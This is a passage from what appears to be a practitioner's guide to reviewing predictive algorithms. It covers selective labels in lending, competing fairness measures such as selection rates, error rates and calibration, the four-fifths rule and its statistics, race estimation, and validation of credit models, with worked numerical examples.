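Defenders of these systems reply that people have the same faults. The psychologist Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, argues that human judgements are inconsistent, biased and "nearly impossible to fix", and that predictive AI usually improves on them. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. People are also harder to inspect. Chicago Booth quotes the researchers Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, who call human cognition "the ultimate 'black box,' even to ourselves". The hospital study partly supports the defenders, since the researchers found the cause in the model's target and could replace it faster than a hospital could retrain its doctors.

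There is strong evidence that mechanical rules usually predict at least as accurately as human judgment. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the scores. Overall, this crude sum predicted parole violations at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. In a later review of 136 predictions, mechanical rules were clearly better than human judgment in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

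Recht also explains why the rules do better. In these comparisons, there are only a few possible outcomes, both sides get the same data, and they are judged only on average. If 70% of applicants with a certain record repay, predicting "will repay" for all of them is right 70% of the time. A loan officer who sees only that record can't tell which applicants are in the other 30%, and will do worse on average by guessing. The officer can do better than the rule only by knowing something the record leaves out, such as a new job that starts on Monday.

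These studies choose the outcome to predict in advance, so they cannot show that it was the right one. A cost model might beat doctors at predicting cost and still pass over sicker Black patients. The argument that models can be inspected also assumes that someone outside the company has access to them. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as rare because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. A faulty model also repeats the same mistake for everyone it scores, whereas loan officers make different ones.

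Inzlicht is right that reviewers should compare a system with what people do now, but he leaves out the other alternatives, which often include a simple rule. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, kept simpler regression models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better. When places are scarce, an organisation could also hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard.

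Going without a system frees money for other things. For example, a college might have £200,000 for counselling at £200 a student, enough for 1,000 students. If it spends £40,000 on a model, it can counsel only 800. If 30% of the students chosen by a simple rule need counselling, the college reaches 300 who need it without the model. With the model, at least 37.5% of the 800 must need counselling for the college to reach as many. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, serving more people does more good than predicting better.

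### Who is in the data and who made the labels

A model can learn only about people who appear in its data. Wang and colleagues point out that Allegheny's records cover families who use public services and miss better-off families who pay for private therapy. HireVue trains its models on people an employer has hired, which leaves out everyone the employer turned away. A reviewer should ask how many people are in each group and how many of them have a known outcome.

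People also produce the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from. A supervisor's rating reflects the supervisor's prejudices as well as the worker's performance. The treatment people already receive can distort labels too. Caetano and colleagues describe a 1990s model that rated pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Doctors recognised that fewer of these patients died because hospitals admitted them at once and watched them closely. Sending them home because of the score could have killed them. The people who produced the records are often the quickest to spot such a mistake, so a reviewer should show them the model's more surprising patterns.

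Data can also be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. From 2015, an Australian government system compared welfare payments with tax records and assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year. Many people's earnings had varied, and the government raised unlawful debts against them. It later agreed to repay more than A$750 million.

A reported input to NarxCare, an American system that flags possible opioid misuse, raises concerns about both consent and relevance. Caetano and colleagues cite a media report that buying medicine for a chronically ill pet may affect a patient's score. Such a purchase is weak evidence of addiction, and the owner presumably never expected it to affect their own pain treatment. For every input, the team should state where it came from, why it bears on the decision and whether people would expect this use. Where people could not realistically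 refuse, as with many public services, the team needs a better justification than a signed consent form.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody observes

Lenders' data is incomplete because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. They contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16.2%. Across all applications, the rate would be 2.2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid and 88.6% if every one would have defaulted. Neither extreme is plausible, but any rate between them is consistent with the records.

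The two sets of records also differ in ways that could mislead a model. For rejected applicants, the loan amount is what they asked for, while for borrowers it can be a smaller sum that the lender agreed to. A model that compares the two groups may partly learn this difference in how LendingClub recorded loan amounts.

Lenders often use "reject inference" to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the method for a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. The bank had declined the people it thought most likely to default, so its borrowers were a poor guide to how the rejected applicants would have behaved. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what the method is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when lenders repeatedly retrain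 a model with such methods, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of relevant cases that the model catches, collapses.

Another check, scoring the rejected applicants with the new model, cannot show whether the rejections were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, scored 264 rejected applicants this way. The model rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium and none as low, and the study concluded that the rejections reflected "genuine credit risk indicators". But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The model was trained only on approved applicants, and its agreement with the underwriters could mean that both were making the same mistake.

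Researchers sometimes choose a different prediction target because data is missing. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses bank account ownership instead of default as the target for its African data. The paper acknowledges that ownership depends partly on whether bank branches and agents are nearby. A lender could not claim that such a model predicts repayment.

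The problem can also perpetuate itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender publishes a model, accepts applicants who score above a threshold, sees outcomes only for those applicants, and repeats the process with the next model. If the first model wrongly rejects market traders, the lender gets no repayment data on them that could correct the error.

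A bank can most directly test whether the applicants it rejects would repay by approving a small random sample of those just below its threshold. Some will default, which costs the bank money and can harm the borrowers, so the loans should be small and the bank should decide in advance how it will treat people who fall behind. Without such a trial, the bank should claim accuracy only for people like those it already accepts, and should show how its results change under different assumptions about everyone else.

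### The questions, the evidence and the reasons to stop

| Question | Evidence | Stop the project if |
|---|---|---|
| What decision will the system inform, and what should improve? | A written aim with a measure of success | Nobody can say what success would look like |
| What does the model predict, and how does that differ from what matters? | The target's definition, and a check against a better measure for each group | The target seriously misjudges a group and the team has no better one |
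| Does it work on the people it will score? | Results on recent local cases that the developer did not use in training | It does little better than chance, or the developer refuses a test |
| Does it beat a simple rule, the present staff and no system? | A comparison on the same cases, including costs | A simpler or cheaper option serves the aim as well |
| Who is missing, and who made the labels? | Counts of people and known outcomes by group, and an account of how staff recorded them | The system will decide about people whose outcomes are unknown, and there is no safe way to learn them |
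| Why does the model use each input, and would people expect it? | The source, reason and legal basis for each one | The model depends on an input that the team cannot justify |
| For a lender, how would rejected applicants have repaid? | The number of unknown outcomes, results under several assumptions, and any trial | The case for approval rests on one assumption that nobody can test |

A team can sometimes fix a failure by changing the prediction target, as the makers of the hospital algorithm began to do. The new model may select different people, so the reviewers have to test it again from the second question onwards.

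## Measuring unequal outcomes between groups

A model can predict the right target accurately and still reject one group far more often than another, or make most of its mistakes about one group. Reviewers can measure such gaps in several ways, and the same system often passes on one measure and fails on another. A vendor's statement that its tool is "fair" is therefore of little use unless the vendor names the measure.

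### Six measures and one bank

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide which borrowers get more time to pay after missing a payment. The model flags the borrowers it predicts will default, and the bank refuses them the extra time. Reviewers test the model on 2,000 past cases from a period when the bank gave everyone more time, so they know who went on to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
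| Flagged, and defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and repaid | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five of the measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people given more time ÷ everyone considered | 50% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 0.625 | 1 |
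| False positive rate (FPR) | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who repaid | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | defaulters missed ÷ everyone who defaulted | 20% | 20% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | correctly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate and the impact ratio show who gets the benefit, whatever the reasons. The false positive rate measures how often people are penalized for something they would not have done. The bank refuses one in five of group A's reliable borrowers, against one in 20 of group B's. The false negative rate measures how often the system misses cases it should flag. A missed defaulter mostly costs the bank money, but in child protection a missed case can be a child in danger. Precision measures how often a flag is right. If flags were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for another, the bank would be refusing the second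 group on weaker evidence.

In hiring, a "positive" usually means the tool recommends someone, so the false negatives are the good candidates it rejects. Reviewers should write down which result they count as positive.

The sixth measure, calibration, applies to the scores behind the flags. A score is calibrated between groups if, for every score *s*:

P(default | score = *s*, group A) = P(default | score = *s*, group B)

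If people with equal scores default equally often, whichever group they belong to, a loan officer who sees the same score on two files has reason to treat the two applicants alike.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose a bank flags everyone with a risk score of 60% or 90%. If group A has 100 people at 60% and 300 at 90%, 330 of its 400 flags are right (82.5%). If group B has 300 people at 60% and 100 at 90%, 270 of its 400 flags are right (67.5%).

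Technical documents often group measures of unequal outcomes into three families, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sets out. "Independence" compares selection rates, "separation" compares error rates, and "sufficiency" covers precision and related measures.

### The four-fifths guideline and the role of chance

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a disproportionate effect on a group (EEOC, 1978).

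Suppose an employer selects 200 of 500 applicants from one group and 90 of 300 from another. The rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the guideline. The gap could be luck, so the reviewers run a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *r* is the rate for everyone, 290 ÷ 800 = 36.25%. The result is 0.10 ÷ 0.0351, or about 2.85. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in 1,000. The usual convention in employment matters is to treat two or more standard deviations (a *z* of 2 or more) as statistically significant, according to training material from NILG (2026), an association of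 American employers.

If the employer instead selects eight of 20 applicants from one group and six of 20 from the other, the rates and the ratio are the same as before, but *z* is only about 0.66. The rates would have been equal if the employer had picked one more person from the second group and one fewer from the first. Even if everyone in two groups of 20 had the same 35% chance of being selected, one group's selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's about 59% of the time.

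A low *z* isn't enough to clear the employer, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of differences consistent with the data. For the 40 applicants, it runs from a 19-point gap in favour of the second group to a 39-point gap against it. For the 800 applicants, it runs from 3 to 17 points against the second group.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 40% and 39.5% give a *z* of about 2.3, although the impact ratio is almost 0.99. NILG warns that significance does not prove discrimination, and that there is no agreed measure of when a gap is large enough to matter in practice. One simple approach is to count how many people the gap represents. In the first example, equal rates would have meant 120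 selections from the second group instead of 90, a difference of 30 people.

The 1978 guidelines allow for much of this. Smaller gaps can count as adverse impact if they are significant both statistically and in practice. Larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers, in which case agencies can look at a longer period or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Agencies can also make allowance for an unusual pool of applicants. For example, if a recruitment drive brings in 200 more applicants from the second group and the employer selects 20 of them, that group's selection rate falls from 30% to 22% and the ratio drops to 0.55, even though the employer selected more of its members.

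### Gaps that the ratio hides

Suppose a basic screening test passes 98% of one group and 92% of another. The impact ratio is 0.94, well above the guideline, but members of the second group are four times as likely to fail (8% versus 2%). With 500 and 300 applicants, *z* would be about 4.1. When nearly everyone passes, reviewers should compare the rejection rates too.

When an employer selects very few people, a small gap in hiring rates can fail the four-fifths rule. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives an example in which hiring rates of 2% and 1.5% fail, while rates of 90% and 73% pass, even though the half-point gap affects far fewer people than the 17-point one.

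A developer can also choose a cut-off score that equalises selection rates even though the ranking still favours one group. For example, a shortlist of 100 drawn from equal numbers of male and female applicants might contain 50 men and 50 women, with 18 men in the top 20. The shortlist's impact ratio is 1, but a recruiter who phones candidates in order until one accepts will mostly phone men. Reviewers should test several cut-offs and look separately at the top of the ranking.

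Developers have often mistaken the four-fifths rule for the legal definition of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim explain that it began as a rule of thumb for deciding which practices agencies should investigate, and that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact in court. Soon after the rule appeared, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed that it could lead to large errors in both directions. But Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found that popular fairness software included it as a "disparate impact metric". Some firms test a model, remove the data behind any gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it can also protect the firm from lawsuits without anyone learning why the gap arose.

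The guideline may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The government's personnel office removed references to them from federal personnel rules on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC has since sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

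Employers still have legal reasons to measure gaps in outcomes between groups. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* noted that the DOJ opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned employers that the opinion "isn't a free pass" to stop monitoring. An ethics review should measure these gaps whatever the law requires.

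### Why the measures conflict

At the bank, both groups had the same precision and false negative rate, but group A's false positive rate was four times group B's. The developer couldn't have removed that gap without changing the precision or false negative rate of at least one group. To see why, take a group of *N* people in which a share *p*, called the base rate, will default.

1. The number who default is *pN*, and the model catches *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them.
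2. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision of 80%, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people the model flags wrongly.
4. Dividing by the number who repay, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

The result is an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

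If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal false negative rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, a group with a base rate of 0.5 has a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, while a group with a base rate of 0.2 has a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The bank could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's rate to 20%, but it would then refuse another 120 people who would have repaid, and the precision of group B's flags would fall to 50%. It could instead lower group A's rate to 5% without changing the precision of that group's flags, but it would then miss 400 of the group's 500 defaulters instead of 100.

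This arithmetic explains a long dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined the scores of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found evidence for both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

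Uneven policing can affect those recorded rates, and the identity can't show how much of the 12-point difference is real.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They set three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group, so that a score of 30% means that 30% of people have the outcome
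- people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups
- people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups

A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't remove the conflict.

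Another exception, for yes-or-no flags, is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses many cases. Few high-impact systems come close to this. The conflict matters most when base rates are far apart. With base rates of 20% and 18%, and the bank's precision and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 5% and 4.4%, a difference few reviewers would worry about.

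If two groups default equally often, a bank can satisfy all three of the theorem's conditions by giving every applicant the average default rate as a score, but those scores wouldn't help it identify which applicants are more likely to default.

### Equal outcomes, equal errors or equal treatment of equal risk

People who favour equal outcomes compare groups' selection rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists transparency and ease of calculation among the measure's advantages. The measure also needs no record of who turned out to be a good worker or borrower, which helps when prejudice has shaped those records. Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and university places, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

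Comparing selection rates does not show whether the organisation chose the right people. An employer could choose carefully from one group and at random from another and still have equal rates. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) calls the measure "seductively straightforward" and finds serious flaws in its design.

The Office of Legal Counsel objects for a different reason, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the exam was itself unlawful, because the department had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The office concludes that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally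 serves a valid business purpose.

The risk it describes is real, but that standard is too weak for an ethics review. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability, an employer required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, so it was the unequal outcomes that exposed the problem. A reviewer who finds such a gap should examine the requirement that causes it, and shouldn't adjust individual results by race.

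Supporters of equal error rates focus on the people the system misjudges. Kleinberg and colleagues describe people who receive higher risk scores than their counterparts in another group but "have done nothing to warrant" them. If every flag brings the same penalty, a result from Chouldechova implies that the difference in average harm to reliable borrowers in two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the bank charged every flagged borrower £300, reliable borrowers would pay an average of £60 in group A and £15 in group B.

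*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. One reason to doubt the measure is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If 800 borrowers certain to repay joined group A, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 7.7%, but the 100 people whom the bank wrongly refuses would be no better off.

The third position is that people who pose equal risk should be treated equally, which in practice means calibrated scores and one cut-off for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues note that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But a calibrated score can be crude. Suppose a lender scores applicants only by the default rate in their postcode. If the groups default equally often within each postcode, the score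 is calibrated, yet it penalises every careful borrower in a poor area.

Philosophers disagree about how much calibration achieves. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common claim that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing" for different groups, and *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a lack of calibration is unfair only in some cases. Whether a score is calibrated also depends on the outcome being predicted. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was close to calibrated for cost but badly uncalibrated for illness.

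No single measure suits every system, but what happens to the people whom the system flags narrows the choice:

- If a flag leads to a refusal or a penalty, give most weight to false positive rates.
- If it leads to help or protection, give most weight to false negative rates.
- If the recorded outcomes are unreliable, give most weight to selection rates, because the other measures inherit the errors in the records.
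- If staff make decisions from a score, require calibration as well.

The team should report all six measures. Before anyone sees the results, it should choose which measure it will use to judge the system and the largest gap it will accept. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a measure that the system happens to pass.

Choosing the cut-off score also requires a value judgment. If missing a case does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm is lowest when the system flags everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + *k*). For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* that range from 2.6 to more than 15. These imply cut-offs of about 28% and 6%, and the lower one would flag many more people. The person wrongly penalized is usually not the person the penalty might protect, so statistics alone cannot determine *k*.

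### When nobody recorded the group

Reviewers can't calculate any of these gaps without knowing who belongs to which group, which many organisations don't. American employers may soon collect less of this data, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces. But the 1978 guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact without this data if an employer has failed to keep the required records and employs fewer members of a group than expected from the labour market.

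People are usually the best source of information about which groups they belong to. An organisation can make answering voluntary, explain why it is asking, and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the team should report the response rate.

The alternative is to estimate race from names and addresses. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with data on where each group lives:

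P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood contains one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 ÷ 2.2, or 27%. An analyst then counts the applicant as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a white one.

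Estimating people's group membership can hide a real gap in selection rates. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 30%, the groups are the same size, and the analyst assigns each person to a single group. If the method puts a random 20% of each group into the other, the measured rates become 38% and 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths guideline appears to pass.

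In practice, the method's errors in estimating race aren't random. It is more likely to mistake Black people for white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and their incomes and chances of getting a loan may differ from those of other Black people. This can make the measured gap too large or too small. If possible, reviewers should check the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their race. The method can't be used to measure gaps by disability. No organisation should use an estimated race to decide an individual case.

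### Overlapping groups and repeated tests

A system can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, while still disadvantaging Black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 50 white women. The selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so comparing by gender or by race gives an impact ratio of 1. But Black women's selection rate is only 0.6 times that of Black men. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) cites Gender Shades, a well-known study of combined groups like these, which found that the performance of three commercial gender classifiers varied with people's gender and skin tone.

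Comparing outcomes across combinations of groups can leave too few people in each for a reliable result. Two sexes, five racial or ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability categories make 80 combinations, so 800 applicants would average ten per combination. The team should choose in advance the combinations where it has reason to expect harm, and pool several months of data for the small ones. If the numbers are still too small, it can read the individual cases and report that the statistics are inconclusive.

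More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If a system has no real gaps, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level still have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value of 0.25% or less. This makes real gaps harder to detect. A sensible compromise is to apply the correction before concluding that a gap is real, but to investigate any large gap even if it isn't significant after the correction.

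Repeated testing can let an unfair model pass. If a test catches an unfair model 80% of the time, a developer who gets five independent attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once. Reviewers should ask for the results of failed attempts and run the final test on data the developer has not seen.

### What gets in practitioners' way

Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included a fraud detector and a tool that identifies skills in CVs. The teams had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to compare and finding data on them. Business pressures also led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Seven teams then attended two workshops, two to six weeks apart, on designing a test of their own system. The researchers encouraged them to continue the work in between, but none had discussed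 it by the second workshop. Reviewers who want this testing done should set a deadline and make sure someone has working hours set aside for it.

Software solves only part of the problem. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use two free toolkits on a model for allocating extra tutoring to students. One toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360, offered more than 70 measures of bias. Participants wanted more help relating the measures to the actual situation and explaining results to non-technical colleagues. Some misused the tools, largely because their workplaces allowed little time for fairness work. Both studies were small and recruited partly through personal contacts, so they can't show how common these difficulties are.

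### Questions for the checklist

1. Which result counts as positive, and whom does each kind of error harm?
2. Which measure will decide the matter, how large a gap is acceptable, and did the team settle both before seeing the results?
3. What are the counts, rates and confidence intervals for each group, and how many people does each gap represent?
4. Do the rejection rates, other cut-offs or the top of the ranking show a gap that the impact ratio hides?
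5. How far apart are the groups' base rates, and could biased records explain the difference?
6. Who supplied the group data? If the team estimated it, how accurate were the estimates for people who had stated their group?
7. Which overlapping groups did the team test, and which were too small for a conclusion?
8. How many models and comparisons did the team try, and where are the results that it did not use?
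9. If the gap is too large, who will find its cause and look for an alternative model, and will the system stay out of use until then?

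## Reviewing credit decisions

Suppose an American lender builds a machine-learning model to approve or refuse personal loans. Its reviewers have settled what the model predicts (default within two years) and which measures of unequal outcomes they will report. They must still decide which inputs the model may use, whether it works, whether another model would do the same job with a smaller gap between groups, and what to tell refused applicants.

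### Inputs and the proxies among them

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their consumer-credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation that implements the Act, describes narrow exceptions in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A lender may ask about marital status to establish what rights it would have if the borrower failed to pay, and it may use age in a statistically sound scoring system.

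Removing the forbidden inputs still leaves proxies for them, such as education. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from the online lending platform Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

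In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status.

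Reviewers can test a suspicious input by measuring how well it predicts group membership or, more informatively, by retraining the model without it. If removing the college default rate leaves the lender's losses unchanged and narrows the approval gap from 18 points to 15, the lender has little reason to keep it. If losses rise sharply, the team should look for a more direct measure of the same thing, such as the applicant's own income, because a college's average is a poor guide to an individual graduate.

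### Validation by people who did not build the model

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on testing models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2 and describes three parts of validation:

- conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense
- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened
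- ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change

For the loan model, a validator would question why the team trained on loans from a period of low unemployment, compare predicted and actual defaults in each score band, and repeat the comparison every quarter. The regulators call this scrutiny "effective challenge". The people who do it need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs to use a model sooner should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

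The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its scope is also too narrow for an ethics review. "Model risk" means adverse financial consequences, so a model that wrongly refuses thousands of reliable borrowers might look satisfactory if the bank still makes money. The definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software, and so probably excludes an automatic refusal rule like the one at Earnest. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other machine-learning models. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems.

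In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. Reviewers should update checklists that still cite the 1997 or 2011 guidance.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

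A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such an alternative often exists because many different models can predict default almost equally well but reject different applicants. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that lenders should therefore have a duty to search for one before they deploy a model. A search has five steps.

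1. Record the current model's approval rates, default rate and profit, and choose the measure of the gap.
2. Train many models, perhaps several hundred. The team can vary the inputs, the settings and the sample of past loans. It can also train models to minimise *prediction error* + *λ* × *gap*, where a larger *λ* puts more weight on closing the gap.
3. Plot each model's accuracy against its gap, and discard any model that another one beats on both.
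4. Apply a tolerance, the largest loss of performance the lender will accept. The lender should set it before seeing the plot.
5. Test the chosen model on recent data that played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the best result out of hundreds is partly luck. If 200 models all had a true gap of 15 points, and each measurement had an independent error of about one point, the smallest measured gap would typically be a little over 12. Testing that model on fresh data would show that the improvement wasn't real.

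Suppose the search produces these models and the lender has set a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points on the default rate.

| Model | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Gap | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 5.0% |
| B | 59% | 48% | 11 points | 5.1% |
| C | 58% | 45% | 13 points | 5.3% |
| D | 56% | 51% | 5 points | 5.8% |

Model B beats C on both counts, and D exceeds the tolerance, so the choice is between A and B. With 10,000 applicants in each group, A makes 10,200 loans, of which 510 default. B makes 10,700, of which about 546 default. Choosing B would therefore add about 464 repaid loans and 36 defaults, so B is more profitable if a default costs less than about 13 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, B earns roughly $31,000 more than A. If each default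 costs $4,500, B earns a little over $20,000 less.

Comparing default rates also slightly favors A, because a lender that approves fewer people can usually keep its defaults lower. A fairer comparison would tighten B until it approved 51% of all applicants, as A does.

The lender should switch to B if fresh data confirm these figures. The 0.1-point rise in defaults is within the tolerance and smaller than the expected sampling error, and 600 more people in group 2 would get loans. But at least 100 people in group 1 would no longer get them, and the reviewers should check that B doesn't refuse them for an arbitrary reason. They should also ask how the team estimated B's default rate, since B approves some people A would have refused, and nobody has observed whether those people repay. A trial with small loans would provide that evidence.

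### What a search can prove

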